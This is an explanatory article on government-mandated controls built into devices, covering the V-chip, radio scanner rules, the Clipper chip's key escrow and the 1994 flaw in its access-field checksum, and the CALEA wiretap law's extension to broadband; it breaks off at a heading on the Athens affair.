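# Government-mandated controls built into general-purpose devices, and what became of them

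## What counts as a built-in government control

A built-in government control is a function that restricts or exposes what people do with a product, and that the manufacturer includes because a government wants it. Governments have sought such functions in telephones, television sets, radio scanners, printers, routers and cars. Some of these functions are still in products on sale, while others failed within a few years.

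Most of these products are general-purpose devices, which their owners can put to many uses. Computers are the clearest case, but phones, printers, routers and cars also qualify. A device mandate is a government requirement that makers build a particular function into the products they sell. Seat belt requirements are device mandates too, but a control, unlike a seat belt, acts on the owner's choices, often against the owner's wishes.

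How general a device is affects what a mandate can achieve. In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), Cory Doctorow compares cars with wheels. If a legislature bans hands-free phones from cars, they are still cars. But nobody asks for a wheel that fails under bank robbers' getaway cars, because nobody knows how to make one that still works for everyone else. Doctorow puts computers with the wheels. Engineers cannot build a computer that runs every program except the one the law forbids. The closest they can come is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches for the forbidden program and stops it. Such a control has to supervise everything else the machine does, whereas a control in a television can be just one more circuit. Doctorow, a campaigner against copy protection, calls the extra software spyware, but plenty of buyers accept something like it. Apple's iPhone contains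 hardware that keeps unauthorised applications off the phone, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Why governments go to the manufacturer

A government can change what millions of people do with their equipment by threatening them with punishment or by having the equipment itself changed. The US Congress faced that choice in 1994, when new telephone networks could make wiretapping harder. In *Code 2.0*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) points out that Congress could have lengthened prison sentences or paid for more investigators. Instead it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could still listen in. There were few such companies, and their compliance was fairly easy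 to check. Lessig calls firms of this kind "regulable intermediaries".

Large firms also have more to lose than their customers do. When the United States restricted exports of encryption software, Netscape and IBM were not going to sell products that broke US rules, so the restrictions held back the software that ordinary people used. Programmers objected that code crosses borders whatever the law is, and anyone with the skill could indeed find strong encryption online. Lessig adds that a rule about how companies write encryption software has a legal advantage, because it leaves individuals free to use whatever is on the market and so avoids a direct clash with any right they may have to speak in code.

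Lessig answers the usual objection, that people will get around such controls, by pointing out that locks are useful even though burglars can pick them. That is a good answer when the aim is to change what most people do by default, but a weaker one when the targets are counterfeiters or smugglers, who have a reason to learn how to evade the controls. The approach also needs an identifiable maker with money at stake. Lessig concedes that the volunteers who wrote much of the early internet's software would probably have refused to cooperate.

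### Four levers

The simplest way for a government to require a control is by statute. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress ordered television makers to install the V-chip, which reads the rating sent with each programme and blocks programmes whose ratings a parent has ruled out. Every new set of 13 inches or more sold in the United States has needed one since January 2000, according to *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011), by the Congressional Research Service. The requirement also covered personal computers with a television tuner and a monitor of that size, according to a consumer guide from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. Manufacturers asked for at least 18 months to retool, and their trade association put the extra cost at perhaps $5 to $20 a set, CBS News reported in *V-Chips For The Next Generation*.

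A regulator can get a similar result by withholding permission to sell a product, without having to catch anyone misusing it. In the United States, this permission is called equipment authorization, and it applies to anything capable of emitting radio energy, including computers with no transmitter. With limited exceptions, nobody may sell, import or advertise such a product until it has met the FCC's requirements. The programme exists mainly to prevent interference, but the FCC's *Approval Guide* adds that devices must "otherwise comply with the Commission's rules", and those rules can contain a control. For example, *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, denies a certificate to an add-on amplifier for radios that work below 144 megahertz if it can boost signals between 26 and 28 megahertz, the region of Citizens Band radio, or if a user could easily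 modify it to do so.

Because a state is a large customer, it can buy or subsidise products that contain the function it wants until they become the cheap and normal choice. The Clinton administration tried this with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip designed to let the government decrypt conversations with a special key. According to Lessig, officials first considered banning all other encryption, but turned to subsidy after strong opposition. The subsidy left buyers free to refuse the chip, and most did.

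Informal pressure on firms is harder to document because it need not produce a rule. The V-chip, for example, is useless unless broadcasters send ratings for it to read. Television executives opposed the idea at first, but on 29 February 1996 they met President Clinton and agreed to create a ratings system. The Congressional Research Service attributes their change of mind to political pressure. They also had a legal reason to agree, because the FCC could have written its own ratings if the industry had not produced acceptable ones within a year, as the FCC (2026) recalled in a notice reopening the subject. In their *Joint Comments* (2026), the Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, the cable industry's association, argue that the FCC's power to prescribe ratings lapsed in March 1998, when it accepted the industry's voluntary system.

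### Firmware, tamper resistance and false positives

Many controls are in firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that runs its hardware. Firmware starts the machine, and in a radio it may also set the channels and the power. It is a convenient place for a manufacturer to put a control because copying code into each unit costs almost nothing and an update can change it after sale. But an owner who can replace the firmware can remove the control, so makers sometimes add a check. Doctorow describes how Nintendo, for commercial reasons, made its 3DS game console examine its own firmware for signs of alteration and disable itself if it found any.

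That check is a form of tamper resistance, which means design that makes it hard to read or alter what is inside a chip or, more loosely, a device. US rules have required tamper resistance in radio scanners. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to refuse authorization to scanners that could pick up mobile phone calls, or that a user could readily alter to do so. The resulting rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), said that the tuning circuitry had to be inaccessible and that any attempt to modify the scanner for mobile phone calls had to be likely to leave it inoperable. Manufacturers also had to describe their protective design when they applied for approval. The FCC announced in the Federal Register (1999) that it would keep those descriptions confidential, so that the applications would not serve as instructions for defeating the design. As a result, outsiders cannot judge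 how good the protection is.

How hard a control must be to defeat depends on how a successful attack spreads. If defeating it takes a soldering iron and an hour of work on each device, most owners will leave it alone. Software controls need to be harder to defeat because one person's method can be shared with everyone else. Doctorow recounts that early copy protection on floppy disks failed after one expert worked out how to remove the check, packed the method into a small file and passed it on, so nobody else needed any expertise.

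Controls that have to recognise something can also produce false positives, in which a detector reports something that is not there, such as drunkenness in a sober driver. Even a small error rate matters when the thing sought is rare. If one page in a million placed on a photocopier is a banknote, and the copier wrongly refuses one ordinary page in ten thousand, it will refuse about a hundred ordinary pages for each banknote it catches, even if it catches them all. Such errors are an annoyance in a copier, but they can leave someone stranded if they stop a car from starting.

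### What the controls do

Sorted by what they do inside the device, built-in controls fall into seven groups:

- Give access. The authorities can read or hear what passes through the equipment, as with the Clipper chip and the wiretap functions under CALEA.
- Mark output. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny dots to the page, from which an investigator can identify the machine.
- Refuse a task. The amplifier that will not work between 26 and 28 megahertz belongs here, and so does a copier that will not reproduce banknotes.
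- Obey a signal. The device acts on an instruction that arrives with the content. The V-chip does this, as does a recorder that stops when a film carries a "do not copy" code.
- Lock the software. The owner of a router, for instance, cannot replace the firmware that governs its radio.
- Watch the user. Sensors in a car look for signs that the driver is drunk or otherwise impaired.
- Report location. In 1998, Lessig recounts, the FBI asked the FCC to make mobile phone companies disclose which cell tower was serving a call.

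One product can combine several of these controls. The scanner rule required both a refusal and a lock, because a refusal does little if the owner can switch it off. If Doctorow is right, making a general-purpose computer refuse a task always means locking its software and monitoring what the user runs.

The groups also differ in how much they rely on people. An amplifier that lacks a frequency band needs no further action. A control that responds to a signal needs somebody to send it, and the V-chip also needs a parent to turn it on. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers* requires a set to mute the sound, black out the picture and drop the captions when it receives a blocked rating, but by default the set must let through unrated programmes, which include news and sport.

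### Four questions to ask of each control

Four separate questions describe each case better than a single label of success or failure. Did a government adopt the control, either by making a binding rule or by securing a firm commitment? Did manufacturers ship it in products that people bought? Did it achieve its purpose, and did it last? A yes to one question is weak evidence about the next, as the V-chip illustrates.

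Congress adopted the V-chip in 1996, and manufacturers shipped it. By July 2001, 40 per cent of American parents had a television with a V-chip at home, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001). But 53 per cent of those parents did not know they had one, and only 7 per cent of all parents had ever used it. The foundation's 2007 survey, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, found that use had risen to 15 per cent of parents. The FCC concluded that year that the chip was of "limited effectiveness" in protecting children from violent television. Most parents had never turned it on. This was a bigger problem than the electronics, since 61 per cent of the parents who had used a V-chip called it very useful.

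The V-chip rule was still in force in June 2026, thirty years after the statute, although the FCC was asking that spring whether the public knew that the V-chip could block programmes. A 2024 survey for the ratings board, which the industry groups cite in their *Joint Comments*, found that 40 per cent of parents used either a V-chip or the controls on their cable or satellite service, but the chip's own share is unknown. Meanwhile, much of the audience has moved to streaming, with 87 per cent of parents saying their children had streamed programmes in the previous two weeks, against 51 per cent whose children had watched a live broadcast, cable or satellite show. The chip is cheap, parents can ignore it, and the early opposition faded, which probably helps explain why the mandate has survived. A control that people noticed every day would be harder to keep in place.

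Congress is now considering a device mandate for AI accelerators, chips specialised for training and running AI models. The Chip Security Act, one of three such bills under consideration for the annual defence bill in November 2026, would require a means of detecting whether exported chips are in forbidden countries. The semiconductor industry's trade association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of that association, privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). CNAS, which favours developing controls of this kind, cites the iPhone's security module as a model and the Clipper chip as a warning. It also cautions that commercial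 security hardware is not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who physically has the chip, as a smuggler's customer would. Other proposals would extend such controls to all computing devices.

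## The Clipper chip: a government key in encryption hardware

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls to protect them from ordinary eavesdroppers, but the US government kept a copy of every chip's key. Storing a copy of an encryption key with a third party so that the authorities can obtain it is called key escrow. The White House announced the chip on 16 April 1993, and it was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. Officials continued to promote other forms of key escrow until near the end of the decade.

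The government developed the Clipper chip in response to the TSD-3600, a telephone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992 and was about to sell. The device plugged in between a telephone's base and handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the usual commercial cipher. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, hurriedly designed an alternative that police could decrypt, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. AT&T recalled the DES devices and released a Clipper version, the TSD-3600E. No other company made a full product with the new system.

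### One encrypted call

A secure call needed a device at each end. After the speakers pressed a button, the devices took about 15 seconds to agree on a key, according to *Big Brother Calling*, Simson Garfinkel's (1995) review for Wired magazine. This session key was a random 80-bit number used only for that call. The devices used the Diffie-Hellman method, in which each device sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret from the exchange. Each device then displayed four characters derived from the key, which the speakers could read aloud to check that nobody had placed a third device between them.

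The Clipper chip used the session key to encrypt the digitised speech with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so an eavesdropper trying every key would have 2^24 (nearly 17 million) times as many to try. The NSA kept Skipjack secret and released it only inside tamper-resistant chips, because anyone who knew the cipher could have written software that used it without the escrow.

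The chip also produced a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe its three parts:

- A 32-bit unit identifier, which is the serial number of the chip.
- The 80-bit session key, encrypted under the chip's unit key. Every chip had a different unit key, and the government held a copy.
- A 16-bit checksum, a short number that the chip computed from the session key and other data, so that the receiver could detect tampering.

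The chip then encrypted the whole package again under the family key, which all compatible chips shared, and sent it down the line. The receiving chip used the family key to remove the outer layer and test the checksum. It could not read the session key inside because it lacked the sender's unit key, but the two boxes had already agreed on the session key. Only wiretappers needed the access field, so to make sure that callers sent it, the designers built the chip to decrypt nothing until it had received a valid one.

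### Recovering the call with a warrant

When technicians programmed a chip, their computer split its unit key into two components and gave one to each of two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department, so neither agency held the whole key. Comparing the components bit by bit restores the key, which has a 1 where the two bits differ and a 0 where they match. Either component alone is a string of random bits that contains no information about the key.

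An investigator with a court order would have the telephone company route the suspect's line to a monitoring site. A decrypt processor, which was a personal computer with a special circuit board, would remove the outer layer of encryption with the family key and display the chip's serial number. The agency would send that number to both escrow agents and certify that it had legal authority for the wiretap, and a government attorney would confirm that authority. Officers from each escrow agent would then bring its component of the unit key to the site on disk. The processor would combine the two components, use the resulting unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call. Both directions of a call used the same session key, so one party's unit key was enough to hear both speakers. The investigator could also decrypt whatever the agency had recorded while waiting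 for the components.

According to Denning and Smid, officers from both escrow agents had to watch the chips being programmed in a secure room, and if one officer stepped out, everyone had to leave. The disks were kept in safes that took two people to open. A chip's unit key could decrypt every call the chip made, so the limit on how long an agency could listen depended on a rule that it erase the key when the warrant expired, and on auditors who would look for proof that it had. By mid-1994 the escrow agents had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

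### Why sixteen bits were too few

The scheme depended on callers sending a genuine access field. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) examined what would happen if they did not. The NSA had lent Blaze a prototype plug-in card for laptops, built around Capstone, a related but more capable chip than Clipper. He connected the card to a Sun workstation through a card reader and fed it altered access fields through its normal interface to see which it accepted. The card rejected a field from an earlier session and a field with a single bit changed.

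Without the sender's unit key, the receiving chip could not check whether the 80 bits in the middle of the field really held the session key, so it relied on the checksum alone. The checksum was 16 bits long and so had 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If the chip was given a random 128-bit string, removing the outer layer of encryption left a random number in place of the checksum, with a one in 65,536 chance of being correct. Someone who wanted to cheat could therefore generate random strings, try each on their own card, and keep the first that passed, which would take 65,536 attempts on average.

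Each attempt took Blaze 38 milliseconds, so the whole search would take about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. An unmodified device at the other end would accept the forgery and decrypt as usual, so its user would notice nothing. An investigator who opened the same field with the family key would find a meaningless serial number and 80 random bits where the session key should have been.

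Each extra bit of checksum doubles the time needed to match it by luck. At the speed of Blaze's card, matching a 32-bit checksum would have taken one card about five years. NIST explained why the designers had stopped at 16 bits in two replies, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. Communications engineers had at first opposed any checksum, because a single wrong bit on a noisy line could block a legitimate call. They accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of those and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. Blaze suggested sending only 64 bits of the encrypted session key and giving the spare 16 to the checksum. A wiretapper would then have had to find the missing bits by trial, which would have taken perhaps a few seconds per call.

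NIST also said that the designers had known about the weakness and that it hardly mattered for telephones. Blaze agreed with the second point, since nobody would wait 42 minutes for a call to connect. The AT&T device was safer still, because it had no port for testing forged fields and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. The attack did not expose any user's conversations. It did threaten the government's access to encrypted email, faxes and stored files, where a delay matters less, and Blaze demonstrated this with a working file-encryption program. Evading the control in those uses required only modified software, which could spread as easily as the method for copying protected floppy disks.

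The NSA planned to have production cards lock up after too many invalid access fields. That would have stopped the search, but as Blaze had pointed out, it would also have let anyone who could inject noise into a line disable an innocent person's card. Two people who were both willing to cheat did not need to search, because the sender could leave out the access field and the receiver's card could generate one and feed it back to itself. Denning and Smid thought this less serious, since such a pair could use some other encryption. NIST likewise expected evaders to choose another device, or to encrypt their messages before Clipper did. These are reasonable defences of the checksum but poor defences of the programme, since a longer checksum would have done nothing about people who did not use Clipper.

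### A voluntary standard with inducements

U.S. law never required anyone to make, buy or use a Clipper chip. In February 1994 the government adopted the design as the Escrowed Encryption Standard, a voluntary federal standard for sensitive but unclassified telephone, fax and data traffic. Officials relied on the government's purchasing power and export rules to spread it further.

The government began buying the devices before the public announcement. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a secret briefing from the FBI's director to the National Security Council, set out a plan to buy 9,000 of the AT&T boxes, mainly with money from forfeited criminal assets. They would cost about $1,000 each, about half what the FBI was then paying for comparable secure telephones. The briefing does not show that the boxes were delivered, but AT&T did win a promise of substantial government orders in return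 for its cooperation. In 1995 the box cost $1,295, and AT&T told Garfinkel that its customers were mostly federal, state and local governments. According to the caption of a photograph of the device's interior, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

Export rules gave the government more leverage. US law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and in the early 1990s the department usually turned down products with keys longer than 40 bits. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that many firms could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one at home as well. But products with key escrow could go to most foreign customers after an initial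 review, so a company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad had a commercial reason to build in the government's key.

Critics suspected, with some reason, that the scheme would become compulsory. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, quotes a classified 1992 FBI report that argued for prohibiting any encryption the police could not decrypt in real time. Congress never agreed to that, and CALEA, the wiretap law it passed in 1994, left telephone users free to encrypt.

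### The case for escrow and the case against

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was the best-known defender of Clipper outside government. The government invited her and four other outside experts to examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk that it contained a hidden weakness. Denning and her co-author Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme at NIST, argued that court-ordered wiretaps had been essential in cases of organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism, and that encryption without escrow would end them. They argued that Clipper would preserve the wiretaps and still give the public a stronger cipher than DES.

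Most telephone calls in 1994 had no encryption, so Clipper compared favourably with ordinary telephones. Even Garfinkel, who warned activists under FBI investigation against using it, thought it might suit people worried about crooks, corporate spies or foreign governments. Splitting each key between two agencies was also a serious attempt to prevent abuse by officials, but Denning and Smid say they do not assess the effectiveness of the safeguards.

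Kehl and colleagues report that two of the 320 comments NIST received when it invited them in 1993 were favourable, and that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip in a CNN/Time poll in March 1994. Many of the commenters did not want the government to hold their keys. Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented the Diffie-Hellman method, objected that escrow would again make people trust a third party with their keys, which public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. A store of everyone's keys would also tempt spies and thieves. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

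The best answer to Leahy is that criminals also use ordinary telephones, which they know the police can tap. If Clipper had become standard equipment in offices and shops, many criminals would have used it too. But that required mass sales, which the chip was unlikely to achieve. It cost $26 once programmed, according to Crypto Museum, at a time when computers were becoming able to encrypt in software for almost nothing. The government could not offer a software version without publishing the Skipjack algorithm, which it was keeping secret to protect the escrow.

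It is hard to say how much the police lost when Clipper failed. Blaze pointed out in 2011 that investigators had met encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest federal count, and that they still got the evidence in all six. Denning now says, in an interview with Jarvis and Martin, that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption in the 1990s either. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told them that the agency's warning was right and that the harm from unbreakable mass-market encryption is only beginning to show. Blaze's figures predate 2014, when Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, so they do not disprove Baker's claim.

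### From Clipper to key recovery

The administration softened its position in July 1994, when Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, a critic of the export rules. He offered to work with industry on a different escrow system for computer networks, one that could run in software and would not depend on a secret cipher. Later proposals let companies choose their own cipher, with keys of up to 64 bits, and had government-certified private firms, rather than federal agencies, hold copies of the keys. Opponents called these proposals Clipper II and Clipper III.

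By 1996 officials were speaking of "key recovery" and presenting it as a service to customers, who might lose their own keys. In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption, such as DES, for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Licences would last six months at a time, and companies that made no progress could lose them. After the two years, exports of anything over 40 bits would need escrow. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop the technology, and it eventually grew to more than fifty members.

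It is unclear how many of the alliance's members meant to deliver. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, told Jarvis and Martin that some members sincerely wanted to help and others just did not want to say no to the government. In September 1997, while his company belonged to the alliance, he wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

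Foreign governments did not take it up either. In 1997 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, declined a US request to endorse key recovery. The European Commission rejected the idea outright that October, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay offline. The same year, a group of prominent cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that a system on the scale the police wanted would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than encryption without key recovery, and that nobody yet had the competence to build one.

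President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996. In September 1999 the White House announced the end of almost all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, regardless of key length, and so gave up its main means of persuading companies to adopt escrow.

### Why key escrow failed

Blaze's discovery probably did most damage to the government's claim to technical competence. Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip, and the timing fits, since the New York Times put the flaw on its front page in June 1994 and Gore wrote his letter in July. But the AT&T device was expensive and unpopular before the flaw was known, and Blaze himself believes that escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder design. The flaw also cannot explain why the later schemes failed, because they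 did not use Clipper's access field.

The best evidence on the fate of the wider policy comes from Jarvis and Martin, who in early 2021 interviewed eleven people from the NSA, the White House, the Commerce Department, industry and the privacy movement. Most of them considered industry the most important influence, particularly its warning that foreigners would not buy American products to which the US government held a key. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". The sample is small, the interviewees were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, and some had reputations to protect. But the former officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of Microsoft, which led the lobbying.

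The warning about foreign buyers may have been a better political argument than an economic one. Baker thinks nobody examined it closely. He suggests that companies could have left the keys for products sold in Turkey with the Turkish authorities, but none wanted to try, and no one would have believed a market study from the NSA. After the OECD and the European Commission rejected key recovery, the companies no longer needed to prove that the warning was right.

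Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, gave individuals strong encryption, but it was so hard to use that McConnell remembers it as a minor factor in policy discussions. Commercial alternatives had more influence. By 1993 a software trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones, which made it easy to argue that buyers would go elsewhere.

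Congress contributed mainly by passing none of the bills its members introduced to restrict or free encryption, so the administration never got a law that could have made escrow compulsory. Two scholars argued in 2003 that the administration backed down because Congress was about to free encryption by statute, but none of the eleven interviewees treated Congress as decisive. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the majority. He saw little influence from industry and credited public anger over privacy, together with court rulings that export controls on encryption code violated free speech. McConnell says the court cases never came up as a material factor in the policy papers sent to the president.

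Public opposition and industry pressure are hard to separate, because technology companies supported the privacy groups and lobbied with them. Baker doubts that the privacy groups could have won alone. The companies were in a stronger position because the policy depended on their cooperation, which no law required. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that everybody understood the policy would not work if the companies did not want it to.

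## Wiretap capability in telephone and internet equipment

Eight months after the U.S. government adopted the voluntary Clipper chip as a standard, Congress passed a mandatory wiretapping law, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA. It requires telephone companies to keep their networks capable of lawful interception, or legally authorized wiretapping through functions built into the network. The law is still in force, and the FCC has extended it to broadband and internet calls.

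Police could once wiretap a suspect by finding the copper wire that ran to the suspect's home. By the early 1990s that was no longer enough, because mobile networks could handle only a limited number of wiretaps at once and features such as call forwarding could take a conversation off the tapped line. The FBI gave Congress 183 instances in which technical obstacles had kept agencies from fully carrying out authorised surveillance, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), a federal appeals court ruling on the scope of CALEA. The FBI was counting obstacles rather than failed prosecutions, but its list showed that the problem already existed, whereas its warnings about encryption were mostly about the future.

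### From warrant to copied call

The police get their surveillance powers from laws older than CALEA, and CALEA adds no new ones. Those laws set different conditions for different kinds of surveillance. To listen to a conversation, investigators need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to suspect one of a list of crimes and also find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. A pen register order, which covers only the numbers a phone dials, is much easier to get, because an officer just has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation.

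The carrier's equipment must be able to act on either kind of order. CALEA lists four capabilities:

- Isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without picking up anybody else's.
- Supply "call-identifying information", meaning the dialling or signalling data that show where a communication came from and where it went, if the carrier can reasonably obtain it.
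- Deliver both in a form that the government can send on to a site away from the carrier's premises.
- Do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other communications and the secrecy of the wiretap.

Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, describe how a wiretap works in a switch, the computer that connects one telephone line to another. Their example is a model made by the Swedish company Ericsson. The police bring a warrant to the telephone company, where an employee enters the suspect's number in a management program. The program passes the request to interception software in the switch. When the suspect's phone makes a call, that software copies the conversation into a second stream and sends it down a line to the police, while the original call continues normally.

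The management program lists the wiretaps that staff have requested, and the switch lists the wiretaps in operation. An auditor can compare the two lists. A wiretap that appears only on the switch's list is a good sign that somebody is listening illegally.

CALEA also requires that any interception inside a carrier's switching premises have both legal authority and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees, so the FBI may not switch one on from its own offices.

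### What the carriers got in return

Congress authorised $500 million over four fiscal years to pay for changes to existing networks. Carriers did not have to modify equipment installed by 1 January 1995 unless the government paid. If a carrier asked for the money and did not get it, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment comply, but they could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". If the FCC agreed, the government had to cover the extra cost or excuse them. The main requirements took effect after four years, and a carrier that then failed to meet them risked a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

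The carriers also kept control of their designs. CALEA gives law enforcement agencies no authority to require a particular design or to forbid a new feature. An industry association can write a technical standard, and any carrier that follows the published standard counts as compliant, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbour. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to write a better one. If no standard exists, carriers must still meet the law's general requirements. Equipment makers have a duty too: they must offer carriers the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

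Two exemptions in CALEA probably prevented the hardest fights over it. The law does not apply to private networks or to "information services", which include electronic messaging and stored data. Carriers also do not have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to undo it. The police could therefore receive a copy of a call without being able to understand it.

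### The dispute over extra capabilities

The Telecommunications Industry Association produced the safe harbour standard, known as the J-Standard, after two years of proceedings and extensive negotiations with the FBI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked the FCC to remove two capabilities from it. The Justice Department and the FBI requested nine more, which became known as the punch list. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept everything in the J-Standard and added six of the nine, two of them only in part.

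Industry associations and privacy groups then sued together. They challenged four of the additions:

- All digits a person dials after a call has connected.
- The numbers of everyone on a conference call, with signals showing who joins, leaves or goes on hold.
- Signals from the suspect's use of features such as call forwarding.
- Signals that the network sends to the suspect's phone, such as busy tones and message alerts.

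The first was the most expensive and the most intrusive. Someone using a calling card dials an access number first and then the real destination, so the police had a good reason to want the later digits. But people also key in bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers. The equipment could not distinguish these from telephone numbers, and the FCC's order required carriers to be able to hand over all the digits on a pen register order alone. When the judges asked how the commission had protected privacy, its lawyer said it had addressed the question "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

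In August 2000 the court threw out all four additions. CALEA defines the information that carriers must supply as information that identifies the origin or termination of a call, and the court found that the FCC had never explained how a busy tone or a call on hold did that. The FCC had also overridden the industry's definitions without showing what was wrong with them, although Congress had given the industry "the first crack" at writing the standard.

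The FCC's cost analysis was also weak. Estimates for the basic J-Standard ran as high as $4 billion. The FCC relied on figures from five software suppliers, who expected to earn $916 million from the basic standard and another $414 million from the punch list. It called the additional costs "not so exorbitant" as to rule out the punch-list capabilities, but its lawyer could not tell the court what amount would have been exorbitant.

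The government won on the two capabilities that the privacy group wanted removed. One was reporting the location of the antenna that a mobile phone uses at the start and end of a call. The court accepted that the police had always been able to learn roughly where a landline caller was from the number, so this capability left their powers about the same. It also helped the government that the Justice Department conceded a pen register order would not be enough to obtain the location, and that the FCC had rejected a New York Police Department proposal to track phones precisely throughout a call.

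The other capability concerned data that travels in packets, each with an address and a piece of the message. Carriers said they could not separate the addresses from the content, so police with permission to collect only the addresses would also receive the content. The FBI said its equipment could separate them. The FCC had kept the requirement while inviting further study, and the court upheld that decision.

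The court had asked for better reasons, so the Justice Department and the FBI argued that carriers would have to upgrade their switches anyway and the punch list would add little to the cost, according to RCR Wireless, a trade publication. The industry disagreed. The FCC (2002) then found that CALEA authorised all the disputed capabilities and ordered carriers to provide them. The lawsuit had delayed the punch list by a couple of years.

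### Extension to the internet

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA to broadband and internet telephony, saying that providers without CALEA equipment were already compromising surveillance. CALEA lets the FCC treat a service as a telephone carrier if the service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service and treating it that way is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC decided that internet telephony replaced ordinary calls, and that broadband replaced the telephone line people had used to dial in to the internet.

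CALEA's exemption for information services was an obstacle to applying it to broadband. In 2002 the FCC had classified cable broadband as an information service under another law, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the Supreme Court had upheld the decision. For CALEA, the FCC now described broadband as a hybrid. It considered carrying data to be telecommunications, which CALEA covered, while storing email and hosting websites remained exempt.

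Universities, which feared the cost of rebuilding campus networks, challenged the order. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the FCC, two to one. CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so the majority accepted that a service could be partly covered and partly exempt. The FCC's reading only had to be reasonable, even if it was not the best one, because courts then deferred to agencies on ambiguous statutes. The universities did get confirmation that private networks were exempt, but the facilities connecting them to the public internet were not.

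Judge Edwards, dissenting, called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". Information services by definition reach customers through telecommunications, so if the law covers that part, the exemption for information services protects hardly anything. Edwards thought CALEA could cover internet telephony but that only Congress could add broadband. He cited the same court's ruling a year earlier that the FCC had overstepped its authority over television receivers. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, agreed that the decision went against what Congress had intended. He said it stretched a law meant for the 1994 telephone system to cover the internet of 2006, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* (2006). Edwards and Leahy seem to have the better argument about what Congress meant, but Congress did not reverse the decision.

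Providers had until 14 May 2007 to comply, according to the law firm K&L Gates. The FCC ruled that this time carriers could not recover the cost of reconfiguring their networks, as reported in RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*. Verizon nevertheless supported the FCC in court. As a telephone company, it already had to maintain wiretap functions, and it may have preferred that its internet competitors have to do the same.

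### The Athens affair

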